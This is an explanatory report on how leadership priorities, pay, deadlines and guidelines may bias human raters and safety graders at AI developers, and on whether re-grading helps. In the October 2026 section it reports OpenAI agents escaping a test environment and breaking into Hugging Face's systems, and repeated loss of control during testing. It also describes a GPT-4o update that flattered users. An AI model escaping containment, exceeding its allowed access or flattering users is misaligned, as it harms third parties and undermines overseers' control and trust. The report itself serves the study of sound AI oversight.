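# Institutional pressure on human raters and safety graders, and whether re-grading remedies it

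## How graders learn what a company's leadership wants

AI developers depend on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to grade what a model produces. Some scores become training data that shapes how the next version of the model behaves, and others go to the managers who decide whether to release a model. Most graders work for the developer or one of its contractors, and many have a fair idea which scores management hopes to see.

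If graders' idea of what leadership wants changes their scores, a model trained on those scores will be fitted to leadership's hopes, and the scores will no longer be a reliable check on risk before release. Re-grading the doubtful items is the obvious remedy, but it helps only if the second grade is free of whatever biased the first. No published experiment appears to have measured how raters at an AI developer change their grades when they learn leadership's priorities. The available evidence is indirect and comes from workers' accounts, experiments on people in similar positions, tests of AI graders, grading records and case law.

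### Two grading jobs

A rater is a person paid to score or compare AI outputs. For example, a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the rater sees two answers. Answer A is short, friendly and reassuring. Answer B is longer and drier, and warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of those tablets less effective. The rater marks one as better and goes on to the next pair.

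Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes what usually happens to that mark. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has four steps. First, raters rank outputs. The developer then combines the rankings wherever several raters judged the same item. Next, it uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output on how well it meets the raters' criteria. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

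*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Any bias in that person's judgement therefore usually reached the reward model without another rater's judgement to balance it.

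A safety grader is a person or AI model that judges whether an output, or a whole model, meets a safety standard. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test prompts that ask for dangerous help, and will not release the model if it fails more than 2% of them. Eighteen responses are clear failures. In six more, the model refuses at first but gives part of the procedure when the user claims to be a teacher. If the grader counts those six as failures, the rate is 2.4% and the launch is delayed; otherwise it is 1.8% and the launch goes ahead. A biased rater has only a small effect on a model, because thousands of other marks also shape it. Here, six judgement calls decide whether the model is released, and the person making them may well know the launch date.

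### The channels

A leadership priority is an outcome that graders believe the developer's senior management wants, whether or not anyone gave it as an instruction. It can reach graders in several ways, some of them entirely open.

Written guidelines are the most open way for graders to learn what leadership wants. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the instructions for the InstructGPT raters, revised them during the project, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. During training data collection, they had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same rater could therefore reject an answer in one phase and prefer it in the other. The finished model hedged on simple questions that had clear answers, and the researchers suspect this was because they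 had told raters to reward epistemic humility. They acknowledge that the preferences they captured depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them, and on the raters being paid.

Guidelines also leave room for interpretation. OpenAI asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as asking them to apply company policy, their own understanding of those words, or the community's. A rater who has to choose will probably do so partly by guessing what the client wants.

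Before any grading begins, a company can select raters who already think much as its staff do, so nobody needs to tell them what the staff think. To choose raters for InstructGPT, the researchers asked candidates to flag sensitive content and rank model answers, then compared the results with their own labels and rankings. They also scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts out of seven, and asked for which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels and six out of seven for the written replies, and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised data.

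Other developers have selected labelers in a similar way. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers picking high-agreement labelers as "super raters", and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes using agreement with experts to decide which labelers to keep. But according to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers did not filter crowdworkers by agreement in an early project in 2022, banned only a few for very poor work, and let the rest interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

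Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check on whether OpenAI's screening of raters had produced their preference for InstructGPT over the older GPT-3. They hired a second group of raters through the same vendors, gave them no screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time against 72.6%). This is decent evidence that the screening test did not produce the preference. It is much weaker evidence about the other ways raters could learn what OpenAI wanted, because both groups came through the same vendors and did paid work for the same client. Anything both groups had picked up about OpenAI's hopes would have affected them alike.

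Pay is a further channel, and it can work against careful raters in a way that is easy to miss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe expert checking as the industry's workhorse for quality control: an expert inspects a sample of a rater's labels, and the company can then attach a bonus or penalty to the result. In their model a rater either judges an item carefully or flips a coin. The chance that rater and expert agree on an item is

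P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

where η is the share of items the rater treats carefully, p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does. Take an item on which careful raters choose the first answer 30% of the time and the expert chooses it 80% of the time. A fully careful rater (η = 1) then agrees with the expert 38% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. A rater who ignores the question and marks whatever the expert probably likes agrees 80% of the time. That last strategy lies outside the model of Liu and colleagues, and items on which experts and careful raters lean opposite ways are probably a minority. But they are also the items on which an independent opinion is worth most.

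Liu and colleagues propose a different check, in which a rater unknowingly labels some items twice and the company checks whether the labels match. Raters are then no longer rewarded for guessing the expert's taste, but one who favours the leadership priority both times can still pass.

Job security matters in addition to pay. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) collects public reporting that describes data work as low-paid and high-volume, with precarious contracts and much of the work going through a few outside vendors. A rater in that position has little reason to defend an unwelcome grade. A salaried safety grader has more security but often more at stake in a launch, such as a bonus or shares.

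Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that time pressure encourages snap judgements. A deadline alone might only make grades noisier, but it pushes them in one direction when some grades take more time than others. A safety grader who records a failure will typically have to document it, defend it, and perhaps wait for a new test, while a pass closes the matter. This is an argument from incentives, not a measured effect.

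Finally, a grader may know what management hopes for from a company meeting or a newspaper. Behavioural research gives some reason to think that this knowledge alone can affect grades. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of that research to argue that people often have no settled opinion to report and build one on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. Management's hopes would be very salient to a grader looking at six half-refusals in launch week. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test an employer's wishes as a cue, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. If knowing what leadership hopes for does affect grades, the effect should be largest on borderline items.

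### Instruction and undue influence

A developer has to give graders some guidance, and much of it is legitimate. Coyne suggests deciding which guidance is legitimate by asking what the graders' judgements are for. He distinguishes three answers, which he calls models of annotation.

On the extension model, raters answer as the designers would on cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. On the evidence model, raters supply independent information about a fact (is this dosage right?) or about what a community believes (would people find this offensive?), and designers are irrational if they ignore it because they dislike it. On the authority model, raters take part as a random or representative sample of the public, something like a small legislature, and their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

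Coyne argues that different models suit different kinds of question. He applies the extension model mainly to style, because there is no correct tone for a chatbot and the company has a property interest in how its product talks. He applies the evidence model to factual accuracy, because the designers typically know no more than the raters. He favours the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election.

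Raters in the ibuprofen comparison judge both tone and accuracy. The developer may tell raters that it prefers friendly answers to dry ones, and a rater who then marks up answer A for its tone is doing the job properly. But suppose the developer lets raters know it hopes the model's medical answers will turn out accurate, and raters become readier to mark reassuring answers as correct. The developer has then spoiled its own evidence, because the grades partly reflect that hope. This second case is undue influence, which means a change in a grade caused by a leadership priority that is not part of the grading standard.

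Safety grading is harder to sort because a standard for failure mixes policy with fact. Whether a partial procedure counts as a failure is partly a policy question, which the developer can settle in writing before the test. But no instruction can settle whether the leaked part would help someone do harm, because that is a question of fact. Coyne recommends separating such questions and using a different method to collect judgements on each. He also allows for a mixed case, in which the designers want graders to track an objective standard. The designers should then choose graders for their ability to track it, not for how attuned they are to the designers. Leaders who sincerely want to know how dangerous their model is would be in this position, so agreement with staff is a poor way to choose their graders.

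This way of drawing the line misses cases where leadership openly writes a lenient standard. Graders who apply it faithfully are under no undue influence, but the result can still mislead anyone who takes "passed" to mean "safe". Coyne discusses a related problem he calls misattribution, in which a developer presents grades as the independent judgement of others while still selecting and instructing the graders as in the extension model. Responsibility for harm then seems to pass partly to the graders, although the developer kept most of the control. OpenAI's researchers were open about this in 2022, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's project of the same year leaned towards the evidence model, but its staff discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' own judgement, though he grants that the work may have required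 it.

### The grade equation

A simple equation separates the things that can go wrong with a grade:

grade = true quality + shared bias + individual error

True quality is the score an item deserves under the written standard. That standard includes the company's taste in style, so leadership's preference is part of true quality on questions of style, but not on questions of fact or risk. Suppose a response deserves 60 out of 100 for safety and the pass mark is 65.

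Shared bias is an error in the same direction across graders. For example, if everyone grading a response knows the launch is close, that might add 8 points to each grade. Individual error differs from grader to grader, so for three graders it might be +3, −4 and +1.

The three graders give the response 71, 64 and 69, an average of 68, and two of them pass it. Without the shared bias of 8 points, they would have given it 63, 56 and 61, and all three would have failed it. Adding more graders would reduce the individual error in the average but not the shared bias. Pressure on only one grader out of many acts like individual error and mostly averages out. A known launch date or a common employer is more troubling because it affects all the graders.

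High agreement between graders does not rule out shared bias. The first two grades, 71 and 64, differ by 7 points, which is the difference between the graders' individual errors of +3 and −4. True quality and shared bias cancel out because they are the same in both grades. If the shared bias rises to 20 points, the grades become 83, 76 and 81, and all three graders pass a response that deserves to fail. Their grades are still as close together as they would be with no shared bias. Comparing graders with the developer's own staff will not reveal the bias if the staff share the hope. Consistency over time does not rule out bias either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who would give steady answers on a retest while measuring something other than what the developer intended.

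Some evidence also suggests that apparently careless errors do not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of human ratings of AI outputs and harms, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These findings provide no evidence that employers cause the inconsistency, but they make it risky to assume that disagreement about harm is noise that averages out.

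Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk examine the effects of a shared bias with a different cause, stress. Suppose a fraction f of all labels comes from raters under stress, and stress adds δ to their chance of preferring a certain kind of answer. The share of all labels favouring that kind of answer then rises by f × δ. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, the share rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels does not remove the extra three points, even if every rater works alone and unaware of the others.

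Similarity between raters causes a separate problem. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same distressing material tend to make similar errors, so each additional rater adds less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider groups of 200 raters with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so a workforce of 1,000 is worth about 48 independent raters. The three-point shift stays the same size, but it becomes harder to measure.

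Training can enlarge a three-point shift. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, a move from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' reward scores. Optimising the chatbot against those scores then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds rise about 3.3 times in the ideal case. Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its predictions with labels they have set aside. If the same raters produced those labels, the labels lean the same way and the test would miss the problem.

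As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say, all of this is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. But the algebra does not depend on stress being the cause. If a fifth of graders know a leadership priority, and knowing it moves their choices by 15 percentage points, the data shift by the same three points. It is uncertain whether real leadership priorities move graders nearly that much.

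Actual influence is undue influence that changed a grade or a decision. Apparent influence exists when the circumstances would lead an informed outsider to doubt the grade, whether or not it changed. (Courts define both more exactly.) A safety grader whose bonus depends on the launch, but who would have passed the six half-refusals anyway, is under apparent influence only. Another grader with no visible stake may pass them because of a senior manager's remark. That is actual influence, and it has changed the release decision even though the file gives an outsider no reason to doubt it.

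## What raters and safety staff report

Raters and safety staff at several AI developers have told journalists and researchers what they believed their employers wanted. Nobody has published the matching grades, so these accounts are better evidence of pressure than of its effect on grades. They do show where in the process the pressure acted. xAI and Apple put contested priorities into written guidelines before grading began. Google's raters describe short deadlines and colleagues who persuaded them to change grades. At OpenAI, managers once heard testers' doubts and launched anyway. Re-grading might help where the first grading was rushed, but not where someone overruled a sound grade.

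### Guidelines at xAI and Apple

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, employs raters whom it calls AI tutors. Business Insider described their training documents in February 2025. As CBS News summarises that investigation, xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It told them that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also that Grok should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. One worker told Business Insider that the general idea seemed to be to train a MAGA version of ChatGPT.

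xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has been open about what he wants. He sees other chatbots as left-leaning, as PolitiFact reports, and says xAI aims for "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". On that view the guidance removes a bias that tutors would otherwise bring with them. This is a fair point as far as it goes, because a company that wanted a neutral chatbot and thought its raters leaned left would have to tell them something of the kind. But the errors that xAI reportedly named all lie on one political side.

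The instruction about debates leaves tutors the most room to guess. Suppose an answer says economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The tutor grading it has to decide whether both sides have merit. A tutor who has read the rest of the guidance and knows Musk's views from his posts has a strong hint about which verdict would be welcome. No published grades show whether tutors acted on such hints.

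Grok's later behaviour is poor evidence on this point. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI blamed both episodes on changes to the instructions and code around the finished model, which tutors' grades do not affect. Even if that explanation is incomplete, an offensive answer could come from the training text, the grading or the instructions, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

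Raters at TransPerfect, a contractor, evaluate answers from Apple's AI models. In September 2025 Politico compared their guidelines from 2024 with a version from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the White House. According to Particle News, an automated news digest, Politico found that Apple had added Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan, vaccines and elections to the sensitive topics, referred to Trump more often, and removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Under a new category, "Apple Brand Impacts", raters had to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive.

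MobileSyrup (2025) compares the two versions of Apple's guidelines on a single prompt, which asks why Trump supporters are so radical. In the older version, Apple called this a possible example of discrimination based on political affiliation. In the newer one, it asked raters to scrutinise the word "radical" and explained that applying it to a whole group could be stereotyping. The prompt was a problem under both versions, and the newer one mostly adds explanation, so a rater might well have given an answer the same grade under either.

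Apple told Politico that claims it had "shifted this approach or policy are completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses for evaluation. Phil Shawe, co-chief executive of the contractor TransPerfect, also called the claims completely false in a statement that 9to5Mac reprinted. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year. AppleInsider, which is critical of Politico's story, points out that both companies denied a change of policy but did not deny that the guidelines change.

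The number of updates weakens Politico's comparison. If guidelines change 70 times in a year, any two versions several months apart will differ in many places, and some of the differences will look political. Only the full set of versions would show whether the changes about Trump clustered after the election.

The brand category is more troubling, because the conflict of interest exists whatever Apple's reasons for introducing the category. Suppose a user asks whether Apple slowed down older iPhones, which Apple admitted in 2017 to doing on phones with ageing batteries. A rater who knows that Apple considers the subject sensitive might prefer a vague answer to a correct one. But the "sensitive" label might instead make the rater check the answer more carefully. The published reports do not establish which happened.

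The reports also do not describe xAI or Apple changing a grade after a rater gave it. The companies changed the standard, or in Apple's case perhaps only its wording. On questions of tone and policy, a rater who followed the new text was following an instruction, which is not undue influence. Re-grading under the same guidelines would mostly reproduce the first grades. To measure the effect of the change, someone would have to have similar raters grade the same answers under the old and new versions, and look most closely at the questions of fact.

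### Google's contract raters

The Guardian's September 2025 report on the people who rate Google's AI products is mainly about working conditions. Many of these raters work for GlobalLogic, a contractor. One said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, during which they had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each.

Complaints about pace are older than that. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed raters at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture, who were working on Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini chatbot. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes thousands of contract workers who reportedly reviewed answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists time pressure and unclear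 evaluation metrics among the complaints of US data workers. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, so their report is better evidence of which complaints exist than of how common they are.

A rater with half the time will check fewer facts, and false claims take longer to catch in fluent answers than in clumsy ones. Hurried raters would therefore tend to favour fluent answers, and raters working to the same deadline would share this bias.

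TechCrunch reported a related change in December 2024. GlobalLogic's raters had been able to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but Google now wanted them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is true, but an answer's style can still impress a rater who cannot judge whether its claims about heart disease are correct.

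The Guardian's raters also described "consensus meetings", in which two people who had graded the same item differently had to agree on a grade. One rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing theirs. Among the rater cases, this is the clearest account of grades changing. Suppose two raters give a response 40 and 70, and the more forceful one talks the other up to 70. The file then has both raters at 70, although the average of their independent grades was 55. If the company keeps only the agreed grades, nobody can later tell that the raters disagreed.

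But the pressure in these meetings came from a colleague, and the raters' account does not show that the forceful raters were arguing for what Google wanted. Meetings can also improve grades, for example when one rater has noticed an error the other missed. The simplest precaution is to record both grades before the meeting. An independent grader could then re-grade the items where the two differed most, without knowing who won the argument.

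Google told the Guardian that contractors' ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a distorted grade does less damage than it would have at OpenAI in 2022, when most comparisons had a single labeler and were used to train the reward model. Distorted grades could still mislead Google about how good its products are.

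Raters who object to these conditions have little protection. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic employees published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and job security, and that GlobalLogic declined to comment. One organiser estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. AFP reports that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September, after several had complained about pay. The timing does not prove that the complaints caused the job losses, and the complaints were not about grades, but the dismissals may have made other raters more cautious.

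### Rushed and overruled tests at OpenAI

Safety staff are usually better paid than raters and closer to the people who decide on a launch. The Washington Post's account of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 describes the effect of a fixed launch date in unusual detail. Employees said that OpenAI's leaders had settled on a date in May, and that the safety team had to squeeze its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One said that the company planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch, and that "we basically failed at the process".

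OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said that the time had been tight but sufficient, and that the team did not want to work that way again. These accounts are compatible, because a team can complete every test on its list and still have too little time to look into odd results. In a compressed week, a safety grader with six half-refusals to sort would have had less chance to ask a colleague or run the prompts again.

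The Post's sources described a rushed test but did not say that anyone altered a result. Re-grading suits this problem because OpenAI still had the model and could repeat the tests at a normal pace. If the second results matched the first, the haste probably did no harm. But a repeat after the launch can only lead to a recall or a correction, and by then millions of people may be using the model.

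On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these remarks against the positive results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

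In this case, the testers were right and the company overruled them. Re-grading would not have helped, since a second group of testers might have reported the same unease and been overruled again. The fault was in how OpenAI combined the evidence. It had no launch test for sycophancy, so it weighed the testers' impressions against numbers. Those numbers also shared a bias, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when they rest on such impressions.

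The review is strong evidence that OpenAI overruled its testers, because a company has little reason to invent such a mistake. It is much weaker evidence of undue influence. OpenAI said it went ahead because of positive signals from users. Its leaders may also have had commercial reasons for wanting the launch, but OpenAI does not say so in the review, and honest misjudgement would explain the decision just as well.

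### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports. Two of the three had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given researchers from METR, a non-profit outside evaluator that depends on developers for such access, six days in its offices to examine the incident.

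The three published their side a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing intellectual property and called the firing "pretextual". The group's letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires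 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI answered on 9 October with a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints in full. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. They said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no further details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They agreed with the letter's points about monitoring and outside assessors.

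Both sides connect the dismissals with how the researchers handled information, and at least two of the researchers say OpenAI brought up their contact with outside safety groups. The two sides disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. The investigation's findings might settle the first question, but OpenAI has not published them. Each side also has an interest in its own version, because the researchers have reputations to protect and OpenAI was under scrutiny from the press and regulators.

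In the statements these outlets quote, none of the three alleges that OpenAI changed, rushed or overruled a grade. METR had already published its report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals came too late to change its findings, but they may affect later judgements by other people. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI replied that its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms.

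A safety grader who still works at OpenAI may have no more access to the investigation's file than the public does. If that grader believes Wang, the dismissals could make giving a failing grade feel risky even if OpenAI's account is true. This is a clear case of apparent influence, but there is no evidence yet of actual influence. Re-grading would also miss any doubts that a grader had become too cautious to write down.

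California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a broader accusation on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In a later newsletter he wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If OpenAI's safety staff raised those flags, this would be another case of staff being overruled, but the newsletter, as reported, does not identify who raised them.

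California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on any of this. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

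Most of the complaint, as these outlets describe it, concerns how OpenAI contained its agents and what it told the public. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. This allegation would be the most relevant to graders, but the Associated Press and IBTimes UK do not mention it, and it needs checking against the complaint. The lawsuit could produce better evidence than any of these reports, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and test records.

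### Deference that annotators do not notice

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of observation and interviews with data annotators, who label the images and text that AI models learn from. The annotators worked at two companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria, that labelled images for clients. The study found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators, including clients, strongly shaped how annotators read an image. Earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' own opinions. Clients decided which categories existed, and managers passed these down. Annotators mostly took the categories for granted, even when they were arbitrary, whereas the people in the preceding cases knew that they disagreed with someone.

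For *Whose AI Dream?*, a study of the annotation industry in India, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 people who build AI systems. They found that the priorities of people higher up dictated the annotators' work, and they described annotation as an exercise of power through the way companies organise the work.

A client can decide that vans count as cars, and an annotator who follows that decision makes no mistake. But an annotator who has learned that the right label is whatever the client would choose may apply the same rule when judging whether a medical answer is accurate. Neither project tested whether this happens. Most of the work also predates the large-scale grading of chatbots, and sorting images into fixed categories leaves less room for judgement than choosing between two long answers.

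The interviews suggest that surveys can miss some of the pressure on annotators. Annotators who regard the client's view as the definition of a correct answer will not feel pressured, so they will truthfully answer no if a survey asks whether they have experienced undue pressure. Yet the client's wishes may have affected their work more than the work of a colleague who noticed the pressure and resisted it.

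### Surveys of silence and pressure

A survey that Movchan Agency ran and published on its own website received attention in October 2026 and appears to measure pressure among AI workers directly. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the headline finding that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in the company.

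The 82% is not a reliable estimate for AI workers in general, because it is unclear how many people the agency asked, how it found them, and how many of them were involved in grading. Of those who answered, 72% said they would support some form of pause on AI capabilities. Such views may be common in the industry, or the survey may have mainly reached people who were already worried.

The wording is also broader than the headline. Respondents reported silence about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. Silence in a meeting also doesn't imply a changed grade, since a safety grader might say nothing in front of a senior manager and still record a failure later.

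Staff were already concerned before 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant worries about safety among workers at leading AI companies. That report also relied on what people said, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to an investigator.

Boeing provides a better-documented comparison from outside AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify on its behalf that aircraft designs meet safety rules. If they find that a design fails, this can delay an aircraft their employer wants to sell. Their position is much like that of a developer's own safety graders.

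In 2016 Boeing surveyed these employees itself, and the results became public through a congressional inquiry into two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such worries make complaints a less reliable way to detect influence, since a company might receive few complaints either because there is little pressure or because staff are afraid to report it.

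In 2021, after the crashes, the FAA ran its own survey of a small sample of these employees. About 35% reported problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the regulator. Boeing said it took the matter seriously. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their similar results do not show that pressure stayed constant over the five years. In 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that Boeing's reorganisation of the programme had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and on whom to furlough first.

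The Boeing figures apply only partly to AI. Boeing's employees act for a regulator and have a formal duty separate from their duty to the company. They also have a name for undue pressure and somewhere to report it under the FAA's rules. Most safety graders at AI developers have no equivalent. This could leave them more exposed to pressure but less likely to recognise it and report it in a survey.

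The shift in a set of grades is again f × δ, the share of graders affected multiplied by how far their choices move. Even a perfect survey of perceived pressure would give only a rough idea of f and almost none of δ, which matters most for the grades. Suppose 39% of a developer's safety graders feel pressure, and it makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pass a borderline response. The pass rate on such responses then rises by 3.9 points. If those graders all resist the pressure, it does not change the rate. If half of the remaining 61% defer by the same 10 points without noticing, that alone raises the rate by about three points. The survey result would be 39% in all three cases. Estimating δ requires giving the same items to people who know what the client wants and to people who do not, then comparing their grades.

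## Experiments on people who know what their client or audience wants

Psychologists and economists have run close versions of this comparison, though not with AI raters. They randomly choose which participants learn what answer an audience or client would like. The estimated effects range from nothing measurable to a shift that could reverse a close safety decision. They tend to be larger when people hear a direct request or have a client, and when the scoring leaves room for judgement.

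### Audiences with known and unknown views

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied accountability, by which he meant expecting to have to justify one's views to others. In one of his 1983 experiments, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises, some participants expected to explain themselves to a person they knew to be liberal or conservative. They shifted their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Participants who did not know their audience's views did not shift, but they reasoned in a more complex way, apparently trying to anticipate objections.

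*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) then tested when people respond in each way. The researchers asked 325 participants about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The researchers had everyone else sign their names and told them they would have to justify their answers to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them learned nothing about their partner, some learned that the partner was consistently liberal, and some learned that the partner was consistently conservative.

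Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal). In this half, the anonymous group averaged 4.8, and people who knew nothing about their partner averaged 4.7. People expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.5, and those expecting a conservative one averaged 4.4.

The test statistics imply that the two shifts were about 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) when answers are averaged over four issues. On a single issue, where answers vary more, the shifts would be nearer 0.5 and 0.4.

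The other half marked the scale before writing down their thoughts. They also knew about their partner from the start, yet their positions barely differed between groups. This surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be a shortcut that needs no thought. They concluded that people preparing for the conversation had tried to imagine how their partner saw the issue, and had partly persuaded themselves. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift shrank but did not disappear.

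If the same thing happens in grading, extra time will not always protect a grade from pressure. A safety grader who has an hour to judge a half-refusal, and expects to explain the verdict to the launch manager, may spend much of it rehearsing the manager's arguments. But this unexpected result comes from one experiment on political opinions. More time also lets a grader check facts, which the participants did not need to do.

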